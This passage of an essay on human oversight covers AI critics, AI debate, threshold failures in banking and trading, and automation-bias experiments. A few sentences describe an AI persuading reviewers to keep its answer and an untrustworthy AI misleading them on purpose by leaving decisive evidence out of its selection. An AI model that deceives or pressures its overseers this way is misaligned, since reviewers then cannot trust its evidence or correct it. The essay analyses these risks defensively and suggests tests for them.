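Some researchers hope to get the benefits of an argument without its persuasive effect by having an AI argue against the work under review. A critic is an AI that looks for faults in the work and describes them to the reviewer. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides between them, on the theory that a good opponent can expose a false argument the judge would have missed.

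An AI critic gives the reviewer something specific to check. If it reports that a program will crash when a list is empty, the reviewer can run the program with an empty list. In 2024, OpenAI's CriticGPT, which looks for mistakes in code, provided some of the best evidence for this approach. Summarising that work, Jain and colleagues note that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than it did alone. An organisation with weak reviewers would gain a great deal from such a critic, but the reviewers would add little to the critic's accuracy.

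An AI critic that reports more real faults also tends to report more false ones, which is the usual trade-off between misses and false alarms. A reviewer who can recognise the false ones is therefore useful. Faults the critic misses are a harder problem, because a reviewer may assume that anything it didn't flag is correct.

Trials of debate have had good results when the debaters know something the judge does not, such as the contents of a text that only they can read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) both report positive findings. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped little, and extra rounds of argument did not improve the results. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the facts that debaters bring out. That is still encouraging for oversight,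 since a reviewer usually knows less about the work than the AI that did it.

DeepMind's fact-checking experiments included a simple debate, in which reviewers saw a complete case for "Accurate" and another for "Inaccurate". Their accuracy was 64.9 per cent, slightly below the 67.3 per cent of unaided reviewers, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing both cases prevented the over-reliance that a single case had caused, but it also removed the benefit, and reviewers may simply have ignored both cases. This was not a strong test of debate, because nobody had trained the model to argue both sides and reviewers faced twice as much text as in any other group. They could also search the web, so the AI had little information that they couldn't find themselves.

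Both cases also came from the same model using the same search tool, so if the searches missed a decisive source, neither side could quote it. Debaters with different sources would have more to tell the judge and each other.

A single assistant that answers a reviewer's objections offers less protection than either a critic or an opponent. The D^3 Institute at Harvard describes research called *Persuasion Bombing*, in which professionals tried to validate an AI's output and the AI could push back and try to win them over. A reviewer who raises doubts then gets more arguments for the original answer, but needs evidence against it.

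### Evidence is still a selection

When an AI chooses which quotations to show reviewers, it can pass on its mistakes. Showing them everything it found would avoid relying on that choice, but may also remove most of the benefit. In DeepMind's tests, reviewers who saw only the raw search results scored 68.7 per cent, hardly better than those without help, while those who also saw the selected evidence scored 73.3 per cent. The difference between 68.7 and 73.3 per cent was not statistically clear, but it fits the idea that a good selection saves reviewers from finding the useful passage themselves.

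The finding that evidence did no harm when the AI was wrong doesn't show what happens when the evidence itself is misleading. Jain and colleagues divided the cases by whether the AI's final verdict was correct, and point out that its evidence may have been sound even when its verdict was not. In those cases, reviewers could use good quotations to reach a better conclusion than the AI had. If the strawberry evidence had left out the range of 5 to 50 mg, every remaining quotation would still have been genuine, and a careful reader would have had no reason to object. An untrustworthy AI could mislead people this way on purpose.

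An organisation can test for this with a form of planted error. It would take cases with known answers, remove the decisive quotation from the evidence in some of them, and count how often reviewers find the missing fact. If few reviewers find it, the selected evidence is influencing them much as a verdict would. DeepMind's reviewers were free to do their own research, so they could have checked the evidence independently, but that freedom helps little if reviewers lack the time or see no reason to use it.

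Companies can partly protect against an assistant leaving out important evidence. DeepMind trained its assistant to look for sources that contradict a claim as well as ones that support it. A company could also have a second system choose evidence from other sources, or ask reviewers to run one search of their own on a sample of cases before opening the assistant's evidence. The extra searches would take time, but they would show the company how often its reviewers find something important that the assistant left out.

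## Thresholds that decide what people see: evidence from finance

A threshold decides whether a reviewer sees a case at all, while an assistant that chooses evidence influences how the reviewer judges it. Banks and exchanges depend on thresholds because they handle far more payments and orders than people could read. When a threshold fails badly, regulators often publish a detailed account, so finance is a good place to test premise 4 of the erosion argument, that the losses from an automated repair fall on the faults it misses or outweigh its gains. For a threshold, the first half of this premise is nearly true by definition, because reviewers can't find faults in cases they never open. It is harder to say how many faults lie below the threshold, how serious they are, and whether the threshold still does more good than harm.

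### Risk, staffing or recent data

Suppose a bank's software scores 10,000 cases a month for suspicion, and investigators open the 1,000 with the highest scores. As in the insurer example, each extra case of wrongdoing takes more work to find as the threshold drops, so every bank has to stop somewhere and accept that it will miss some.

A bank can set its threshold by risk, deciding how suspicious a case must be to deserve investigation and then hiring enough investigators. The work then doubles if suspicious cases double. A bank can instead set its threshold by staffing, so that only as many cases pass as its investigators can handle. If they can handle 1,000 a month and suspicious cases double between January and February, they still open 1,000 in February, and some cases they would have opened in January go unread. The threshold has risen without anyone deciding to raise it, and the workload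 figures are the same in both months.

Sending 2,000 cases to people who have time for 1,000 may only produce hurried reviews like those at Cigna. But if a bank sets its threshold by risk and can't keep up, it will have a backlog that managers can count. If it instead caps the number of cases sent for review, it clears the rest, which hides the shortage of staff.

A threshold can also follow recent data. For instance, a bank might flag any customer whose payments in a month exceed twice their average over the previous three months. This avoids flagging a business that is growing normally. However, the threshold is based on the customer's own payments, so it rises as they do. A customer who moves 20 per cent more money every month never exceeds about 1.4 times the three-month average, and after a year is moving nearly nine times the original amount without triggering an alert.

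### What a clean sample can rule out

A bank can know exactly what share of its alerts uncovered something suspicious without knowing what it missed. Investigators record when an alert turns out to be a false alarm, but a miss below the alert threshold leaves no such record. Misses sometimes come to light later, as when a woman whose mammogram looked clear develops cancer, but money launderers have no reason to tell a bank that it missed them.

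The remedy is below-threshold sampling, in which people review a random sample of the cases that the threshold cleared. In the example, the bank clears 9,000 cases a month unseen. Suppose investigators open 300 of them at random and find no faults. If a share p of the cleared cases is faulty, the probability of such a clean sample is about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest fault rate that the sample leaves open at 95 per cent confidence:

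(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

One per cent of 9,000 is 90, so the bank could still be missing about 90 faults a month. If its investigators find 100 faults among the 1,000 cases they open, the bank can't rule out from the sample that the threshold misses almost half of all faults. The true number of missed faults may also be zero.

As a rule of thumb, if investigators find no faults in a sample of n cases, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Twelve clean monthly samples, or 3,600 cases, would lower that limit to roughly 0.08 per cent, or seven or eight faults a month, if the fault rate stayed the same all year. The calculation also assumes that investigators recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only half, 300 clean cases in a month are compatible with up to about 180 faults instead of 90. Sampling is also poor protection against a single catastrophic case,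 because a sample of 300 from 9,000 has only a one-in-thirty chance of including it.

Some organisations instead sample the cases just below the threshold. These are likely to contain more faults, and they show whether lowering the threshold a little would be worthwhile. They can't show how many faults the threshold misses in total, because cases further below it probably contain fewer faults, so an organisation that wants to know both needs to take both kinds of sample.

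### U.S. Bank's capped alerts

For years, U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, tested the cases just below its thresholds. American banks must report transactions they have reason to suspect involve money laundering or certain other illegal activity. From 2004 to 2014, U.S. Bank looked for such transactions with a commercial program called SearchSpace. According to the *Complaint* (2018) by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, the program's Security Blanket tool scored how unusual each transaction was for the customer, added up the scores and raised alerts on the accounts with the highest totals. The program also ran separate rules, called Queries, that checked for particular warning signs. An investigator then decided whether to file a report.

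On the software vendor's advice, the bank had set Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts a month. It cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, while the bank was growing. It also capped the six of its 22 Queries that raised the most alerts. An account with a high score could go unexamined because other accounts scored higher. As late as 2012, when the bank had more than $340 billion in assets, it had 32 investigators. Years earlier, an employee had noted that the number of Query alerts the bank reviewed depended increasingly on "staffing levels", and called this a risk.

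Another rule stopped a Query from raising a new alert on any account that had produced one in the past 90 days, even if the earlier alert had led to a report. But an account that has just proved suspicious is a good place to look again. *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), cites a review of three Queries, which found that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts in 2013.

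From 2007 to April 2012, investigators examined samples of alerts just below the Query limits. Official accounts of the results differ slightly. According to the complaint, the bank's staff found in November 2011 that the share of tested transactions that led to a report had averaged between 30 and 80 per cent over the past year. FinCEN describes the same finding as an average of 50 per cent. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, gives the range over the life of the tests as more than 25 per cent and up to 80 per cent. These figures are compatible if results varied between tests, and even the lowest means that at least one in four of the sampled alerts deserved a report.

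Staff asked the bank to lower the thresholds, but it stopped the tests instead. According to the government, the bank's stated reason was a pretext, and it actually stopped the tests because they kept exposing a problem it was not fixing. The head of the anti-money-laundering programme had warned in 2009 that a regulator could easily argue that the results called for more work, and that the staff were already "stretched dangerously thin". In 2013, the chief compliance officer deleted references to the caps from a presentation for the chief executive. The bank also hid the caps from its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which had repeatedly warned it against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff.

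After senior managers learned of the caps in 2014, they hired a consultant, who sampled accounts that had fallen below the limits. Of 68 accounts flagged by Queries, 26 (38 per cent) were "productive or potentially productive", meaning that the consultant could find no reasonable explanation for the activity. For Security Blanket, it was 21 of 97 accounts (21.7 per cent). This standard is looser than the one for filing a report, so the results aren't directly comparable with the bank's own tests.

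The consultant also estimated that a Security Blanket limit of 1,000 alerts a month, instead of 500, would have produced 561 more reports between April 2006 and December 2008. Over those 33 months, investigators would have had to read about 16,500 more alerts, or 29 for every extra report. Managers could reasonably have doubted that this was a good use of investigators' time. The case for raising the Query limits was much stronger, because around half of the alerts sampled just below them led to a report. A bank can't make this comparison unless it tests alerts below each threshold, and U.S. Bank had stopped doing so.

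A later settlement with the OCC required the bank to re-examine transactions from several six-month periods. This produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 late reports on transactions worth about $719 million. Roughly one alert in eleven led to a report, a much lower share than in the tests just below the line. A lower share would be expected if the review reached further below the line, but the review also covered other gaps, such as transfers the software had never monitored. FinCEN attributes 1,528 late reports to the suppressed alerts. A report records suspicion rather than a proven crime, so nobody knows how much money laundering the caps let through.

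The unmonitored transfers are the clearest example of lost judgment in the case. U.S. Bank let people who weren't its customers send money from its branches through Western Union, and SearchSpace didn't monitor these transfers. Branch employees noticed suspicious ones and filled in referral forms, but the anti-money-laundering department didn't investigate the forms until June 2013. Its investigators spent their time on what the software sent them. The consultant concluded that the bank had failed to file about 77 reports because it ignored the forms from June 2009 to December 2011.

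In February 2018, U.S. Bank's parent company, U.S. Bancorp, accepted a $528 million penalty, with $453 million forfeited to the government and $75 million paid to the OCC. In return, prosecutors deferred two criminal charges for two years. FinCEN assessed a further $185 million, but the bank paid only $70 million of this to the Treasury because payments under the Justice Department's actions covered the rest. The bank therefore paid $598 million under these agreements. This total was not for the caps alone, since the penalties also covered other failings, including unreported suspicions about a payday lender who laundered money through the bank. FinCEN separately fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

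The case supports the first half of premise 4, because the losses fell on the cases below the caps, but it doesn't show that the software did more harm than good. Without SearchSpace, about 30 investigators could not have searched the transactions of a bank with more than 3,000 branches, and would probably have found far less. The harmful premise came mainly from the staffing budget rather than the transactions. Better software would not have helped while managers set its cut-off to fit the staff they had. The bank needed more investigators and thresholds set by risk, and it had the evidence to decide where to put both.

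### When AI triages the alerts

AI triage uses a model to rank a bank's alerts, or to close the least suspicious ones, before an investigator sees them. It could improve on a crude cap. If U.S. Bank's investigators had spent less time on the weakest Security Blanket alerts and more on those just below the Query limits, they would probably have filed many more reports without extra staff. A model that learned which alerts tend to be productive could shift investigators' time toward them.

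The model learns from the cases investigators opened in the past. At U.S. Bank, those would have included few cases from below the caps, few repeat alerts from the same account within 90 days, and almost none of the Western Union transfers by people who weren't customers. If the bank also labelled unopened cases as innocent, the model would learn to clear similar cases with confidence, and would keep the old threshold's blind spots. Sampling cases below the threshold measures how many the threshold misses and gives the model examples it would otherwise lack.

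The easiest benefit to measure is a fall in the number of alerts or false alarms, but this alone does not measure misses. Suppose a model closes 6,000 of 10,000 alerts a month, and investigators find nothing to report in a random 300 of those 6,000. The bank has saved much work, but could still be closing about 60 reportable alerts a month. To judge whether that is acceptable, the bank needs to know how many of these its investigators would have caught. It could have some investigators review a random share of all alerts without seeing the model's ranking, then count the reportable alerts that only the investigators catch and those that only the model catches.

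The duties that U.S. Bank broke apply whatever technology a bank uses. A bank must report activity that it has reason to suspect, whether a person, a rule or a model sorted the alerts. American regulators also expected monitoring to match the bank's risks. The OCC wanted someone independent to validate SearchSpace, but found in 2010 that the bank had left this to the person mainly responsible for the program. By these standards, an AI model may close an alert because it is unlikely to matter, but a bank that tunes the model until its staff can handle the remaining alerts is still capping alerts to fit its staffing, even if it has better information about which ones to drop.

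### Trading halts on 24 August 2015

American stock exchanges use thresholds that follow recent data. On the morning of 24 August 2015, share prices fell sharply and automatic safeguards halted trading 1,278 times, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products. Most such products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of securities but trade like a single share.

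The safeguards followed the "flash crash" of May 2010, when many share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Each security has a reference price with a band around it, and no trade may take place outside the band. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016), a study for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the rules at the time. For shares in large companies and heavily traded funds, the band extended 10 per cent either side of the reference price for the first 15 minutes of the day, then 5 per cent until late afternoon. If the best offer to sell reached the bottom of the band, or the best bid to buy reached the top, and stayed there for more than 15 seconds, trading in that security paused for at least five minutes.

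During the day, the reference price was the average trade price over the past five minutes, updated whenever that average had moved by at least 1 per cent, so the band moved with the market. A share that fell steadily by 1 per cent a minute would stay within its 5 per cent band and could lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without a pause. This is a sensible compromise, because the safeguard exists to stop sudden errors and gaps in trading, not to prevent prices from falling.

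The start of the day was harder, because there were no recent trades to average. The reference price was then the opening price on the exchange that listed the security. If no one had traded at the opening, the exchange used the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, which is a fair estimate on a calm day but may be a poor one on a disorderly day. Suppose a fund closed on Friday at $50 and is worth $48 on Monday morning. Sellers ask $51, but nervous buyers have withdrawn and the best bid is $30. The midpoint is $40.50, so the 10 per cent band runs from $36.45 to $44.55. When buyers return and bid $48, the safeguard blocks the fair price and halts trading.

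A threshold calculated this way assumes that opening quotes in the market it is meant to control are a reasonable guide to value. It is most likely to be wrong when quotes are disrupted, which is when it is needed. The exchanges had pointed to this problem in an assessment they submitted in May 2015, three months before the August disruption.

The SEC approved a different rule in its *Order Approving the Tenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2016). When a security opens without a trade, exchanges now use the previous day's closing price, or the last sale if there is no closing price. The exchanges had tested this on past data and found that it would have avoided most pauses. Hughes's *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* found that pauses became more than 75 per cent less frequent after the rule took effect on 18 July 2016. The closing price is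 older than the opening quotes and will sometimes be wrong, as when serious news breaks overnight, but disorder that morning cannot distort it.

The faulty reference price probably explains only some of the halts on 24 August. Gerig and Murphy studied 926 ETFs and found that halts were closely linked to surges in trading and to a shortage of standing orders to buy and sell. Funds with the largest surges were seven times as likely to be halted as those with the smallest. The prices of many halted funds really were moving wildly, so a halt may have been the right response.

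Since November 2017, the exchanges have also resumed trading in a paused security only after its listing exchange has held a reopening auction, which gathers buyers and sellers in one place and should give a more accurate price. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made the safeguards permanent and ended the double-width bands at the start of the day. Narrower bands prevent more erroneous trades but also halt more legitimate ones. Based on past data, the number of ordinary shares reaching the edge of their bands each day could rise from 1.3 to 5.5. The exchanges expected a smaller increase because traders would adjust their quotes, and they agreed to publish quarterly statistics and a yearly review of whether the bands were still appropriate.

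The remedies in this case were different rules rather than more people. Nobody could have checked hundreds of reference prices by hand in the first minutes of trading, and more alarms based on the same quotes would have repeated the error. The most helpful change replaced one number with another from an independent source. Exchanges could also compare every halt with later prices, which made their false alarms far easier to study than a bank's misses.

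### JPMorgan's new risk model

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase changed how it measured a risk but kept the threshold the same. The bank's Chief Investment Office held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. It monitored the portfolio's risk with value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most a portfolio could lose over a short period in all but the worst cases. Exceeding the office's VaR limit should have prompted traders to reduce their positions or senior managers to ask why they hadn't.

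In January 2012 the office exceeded the limit for four days in a row, according to the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*. On 30 January it switched to a new model, and its VaR appeared to fall by half. The bank later discovered that it had implemented the new model incorrectly, and it returned to the old one. By the end of the year, the portfolio had lost at least $6.2 billion.

If a portfolio's VaR is 5 per cent over the limit and a new model halves the reading, the same portfolio is now at 52.5 per cent of the limit, and traders can almost double their positions before reaching it again. This has the same effect as doubling the limit, but a request to double the limit would have been easy to recognise as a request to take more risk. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) found that the new reading let the office end its breach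 and take substantially more risk. According to the extract in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013), the office adopted the model hurriedly and without the OCC approval it should have had.

The threshold relied on an assumption that came from the people it was meant to constrain. The office's traders, analysts and risk staff had often criticized risk measures as inaccurate and proposed changes that would lower this portfolio's measured risk. They may have sincerely believed that the old model exaggerated the danger, and a bank should be able to replace a bad model. But people who are over a limit have much more reason to look for flaws that make the reading too high than for flaws that make it too low.

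Other measures did show the danger. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the Senate investigation, reports that another risk model showed possible losses of $6.3 billion, close to the eventual total, and that one of the office's risk managers dismissed the figure as "garbage". When a separate limit reached about 270 per cent of the allowed amount, the head of the office agreed to raise the limit, calling it "old and outdated". The bank also sent reports showing hundreds of breaches to the OCC. Mother Jones's *I Can’t Keep This Going* (2013) reports that an OCC official agreed at a Senate hearing that the new risk measurements should have been a red flag.

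More automation would therefore have added little, since the bank already had a measure that gave the right warning. It needed a rule barring anyone in breach of a limit from changing how that limit is measured. It could also have run both models side by side for several months and applied the stricter reading, which would have given people time to find the implementation error. Someone outside the trading office must have the authority to enforce such rules.

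### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 shares. The trader then got past several checks. By the time the trader cancelled the order, the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares and European markets had briefly dropped. The error cost Citigroup $48 million.

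The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes how the checks failed. The trader looked at a field that should have shown the basket's total value, calculated as the number of units times the index price. The external data feed for that price was unavailable, so the program used a default of −1. The field showed −58,000,000, and the trader, who was expecting 58 million, carried on.

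A window then opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Most of the 711 were soft blocks, which a trader can override. One of these should have warned that the whole basket exceeded $100 million, but because of the same missing feed, it showed only that the program could not find the basket's value. The missing feed had therefore disabled both the trader's own check and the warning that should have backed it up.

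The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with one click, and overrode them. Hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, still stopped 58 of the orders, worth $248 billion. A final window showed the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Three kinds of hard block were missing. The most important was a limit on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but the bank had never introduced it in London. The second was a limit on orders that were large compared with a share's normal daily trading. The bank applied one, at 95 per cent of average daily volume, to orders that went straight to the market, but not to orders that passed through its trading algorithms. According to the FCA, either of these blocks would have stopped the entire basket.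 The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of large banks, adds that there was no hard block based on price. The bank did have a hard block on individual orders, but had set it at $2 billion for each share, too high to catch most of them.

A threshold tied to recent data also failed. Citigroup's trading system suspended sales of a share once its price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, the bank raised that percentage from 5 to 15 to keep the control from interrupting normal trading. Nobody reviewed the new figure for more than two years. In May 2022 the control suspended only eight orders, and at 5 per cent it would have suspended more. The increase may well have been reasonable at the time, but the bank set no expiry date for it.

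The people monitoring the trades didn't stop them either. The desk's usual monitoring team was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. During the sale, the covering team phoned other desks to ask why the market was falling. A separate risk team used a system that had filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, according to the PRA. That team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

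The trader found the mistake in a different system, which tracked the bank's overall exposure. It should have shown a bet of just over $1 billion on shares rising, but it showed a bet of $800 million on shares falling, and that bet was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order, saw the error and cancelled the order about 14 minutes after placing it. No alert had pointed out the error. The exposure figure was an independent check because it came from what the bank had actually bought and sold, not from the faulty value on the order screen.

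Citigroup's case is poor evidence for the second half of premise 4. Hard blocks and other automatic controls stopped or suspended more than $400 billion of the $444 billion order, so the bank was much better off with them than with the trader alone. It needed more automation, of a very simple kind. Within two weeks, the bank added the $4 billion limit for baskets and the block based on daily volume, cut the limit for individual orders from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price control to 5 per cent. The regulators fined it about £61.6 million in total.

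A fixed limit works well here because no trader on that desk would have a good reason to sell $444 billion of shares in one basket, so it causes almost no false alarms. It also needs no judgment about markets, only a reliable value for the basket. When the data feed fails, the safe response is to refuse the order, whereas Citigroup's system showed a soft warning about the missing value and let the trader continue. A $580 million order that should have been $58 million would still have passed under the new $4 billion limit, and catching it would depend on the trader reading a warning or someone noticing that the figure is wrong.

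## How an automated check changes human attention and deference

Premise 3 of the erosion argument is that an automated repair lowers the attention, skill or standards of the people who remain. Skill and standards change over months or years, but a person's attention and willingness to disagree with a machine can drop within minutes of switching it on. Researchers can therefore test these faster effects in short experiments with known faults and a comparison group.

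A reviewer who gets a new automated checker may start to miss more faults for at least three reasons. Take a radiologist whose hospital installs software that marks suspected bleeding on head scans. After months in which the software has marked nearly every bleed, she may become complacent and glance at unmarked scans instead of studying them. She may also make less effort because she now shares the job of looking, as people often do when they share a task with a colleague. That could happen on the first day, before the software has any record. Or she may study a scan, correctly see a bleed, and then decide she must be mistaken because the software hasn't marked it. Telling her to look harder won't help in that case, because the problem is her lack of confidence in what she saw.

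Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warned that a word like "over-reliance" can hide such differences. Organisations then tend to respond with training or new procedures, which address only some of the causes.

### Steady machines and busy people

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experiments to measure how complacency affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulation on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems, and they had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much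 worse at catching its failures than people with the variable one.

Some of the constant routines performed poorly throughout, so people seem to have relaxed partly because the machine was predictable, and not only because it was good. This complicates the design of a checker, because steady performance is normally desirable.

When watching the systems was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. The harm came when people had other work to do at the same time. Companies that install a checker often give reviewers other work, because they expect the checker to save them time. Parasuraman and Manzey's later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

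A good checker also makes faults rarer among the cases that reach the reviewer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 documents are faulty and a checker removes 40 of them. The reviewer then reads 960 documents, of which ten, or about 1 per cent, are faulty, compared with 5 per cent before. Laboratory studies of visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rayed luggage, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The reviewer could therefore miss a larger share of faults than before, even without trusting the checker or knowing that it exists. A warning that the checker is fallible would not prevent this. The falling block rate of Anthropic's testers over long sessions may be partly due to rarity, though fatigue would produce a similar decline.

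### One hundred events, twelve of which the aid got wrong

To show that automation causes missed faults, researchers need to compare how people handle the same faults with and without it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) made that comparison, and Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched gauges and a map for events that required them to press a button. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six. The researchers told the students with the aid that it could be wrong, but that the gauges and map were always right.

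Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the six unannounced events, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65 per cent of the time, although the correct reading was on the same screen. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The report doesn't give the unaided students' score on the six events with wrong instructions, but it can be calculated from their total.

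| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid correct (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid failed to announce the event (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction (6) | 2.1 | about 6.0 |
| All events (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

In a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, students with an automated aid did better over all 100 events than students without it. They gave about six fewer correct responses on the twelve events the aid got wrong, but about 11 more on the other 88. Skitka and colleagues write in the abstract that unaided people outperformed those with the aid, which is true of those twelve events but not of the total. Someone who saw only the totals would reasonably buy the aid, but it made things worse overall if an error on one of the twelve did more than about 1.8 times as much damage as an error elsewhere.

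The students underestimated the aid's reliability. It was about 94 per cent reliable, both in announcing events and in giving correct instructions, and they put both figures at about 82 per cent. They also reported working as hard as the unaided students did. A company that surveyed its reviewers about trust or effort would have found nothing wrong. But students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the task missed more unannounced events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong instructions. This fits the idea that they had handed over the work, though they filled in the questionnaire afterwards and some may have been explaining errors they had noticed.

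Pilots made similar errors, which matters because students earning course credit may not care much about a simulated aircraft. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. Before the flights, the researchers reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them still shut down an engine, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire.

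People who follow a wrong instruction may not have looked at the other evidence, or may have looked and dismissed it. To find out which, Skitka gave seventy students a written scenario in which a computer and the engine gauges disagreed about which of two engines was failing. The students were told how often each source was right and chose which engine to shut down. They mostly followed the more reliable source and on average favoured neither the computer nor the gauges, although some individuals leaned towards one or the other. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulation had probably not checked the gauges. However, the written scenario made checking effortless because it stated the gauge readings and their reliability. It also compared two instruments, whereas a reviewer often has to weigh a machine's answer against their own.

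### Adding a second person

Adding a second person may not make up for one person's inattention, because people also make less effort when they share work with each other. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone.

In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) tested this with the flight task, comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped watch the display and worked on multiplication problems. Overall, participants missed 31 per cent of the events that the aid failed to announce and followed 54 per cent of its wrong instructions. A second person made no significant difference to either figure.

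If each member of a pair had missed 31 per cent of the unannounced events independently, and either could alert the other, the pair would have missed only about 10 per cent. Perhaps each left some of the watching to the other, or both were waiting for the same aid, so that they missed the same events. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the multiplication problems distracted the second student from watching. In a companion simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center, two-person crews of professional pilots still made these errors, but no pilots flew alone for comparison.

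Two people who would make different mistakes on their own may make the same ones when they share an automated aid. This could happen to the two people who confirm a biometric match under the AI Act, because they share one.

The experiment also compared ways of training people. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no clear effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one on the screen. Students who were taught beforehand how people come to miss events or follow bad instructions followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 for those with ordinary training. This teaching did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed.

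Article 14's awareness clause calls for something close to that training. On this evidence, awareness helps when a machine gives a reviewer a wrong answer, but not when it fails to flag a problem, because then nothing reminds the reviewer to apply the training. For most checkers and monitors, missed alerts matter more.

### Listening to hearts with a failing AI

In those flight tasks, people could resolve any doubt by glancing at the gauges. A doctor listening for a heart murmur has only their own fallible judgment to rely on. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people in this position notice that an AI has started to fail, and whether judging each case before seeing the AI's answer helps them.

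Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were physicians still in training and 11 were experienced physicians. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. In fact, the researchers had fixed its answers in advance so that it got nine of the first ten recordings right, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before listening. The other half listened, gave an answer and a confidence rating, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

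Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. In the last block the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so a correct answer meant overruling it. Participants did this more often than not, yet few concluded that the AI had broken down. Only six of the 48 mentioned a decline unprompted, and 18 did when the researchers asked about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

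Participants who judged each recording before seeing the AI's answer stayed about as accurate in their initial answers from block to block, so the recordings had not become much harder. But their confidence in those answers fell, and did so sooner than their trust in the AI. From the second block on, they were less accurate after seeing the AI's answer than before. Some had listened and reached the right conclusion, then given it up out of self-doubt, which the usual remedies for inattention would not fix.

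Reviewers are often encouraged to form a view before seeing the AI's answer so that their judgment stays independent, but here this brought no overall improvement. In the last block, the group that judged first scored 52 per cent, against 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The lower score may be because each wrong answer from the AI contradicted a judgment the participant had just committed to, so a run of them felt like repeated personal failure. With 24 people in each group and ten recordings in each block, the result is much better evidence that judging first is an unreliable protection than that it does harm.

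The study has other limits. The AI always got worse in the same order, and much faster than a real system normally would. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong, so they can't say how much of that block's result came from the mismatch. Experience made no difference to the results, but 11 experienced physicians are too few to show whether it matters. Participants had no patient to examine and almost no other clinical information, whereas a doctor in a clinic might have more evidence but less time. A malfunction that affected only a few patients would also be harder to notice than one that affected everyone.

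### Labels that people never put to the test

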